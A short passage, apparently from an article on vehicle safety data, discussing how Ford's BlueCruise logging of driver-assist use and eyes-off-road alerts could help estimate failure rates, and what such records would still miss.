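Better crash recorders would explain individual accidents more fully, but calculating a failure rate also requires data from uneventful journeys. One Ford program already records once a second whether BlueCruise is on and whether the driver has received an eyes-off-road alert, as long as the owner has agreed to share data and the car is on an approved motorway. Combined with a complete count of crashes, these records could show the number of alerts per crash, but they would still omit lapses that trigger no alert, such as the San Antonio driver's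 last glances.
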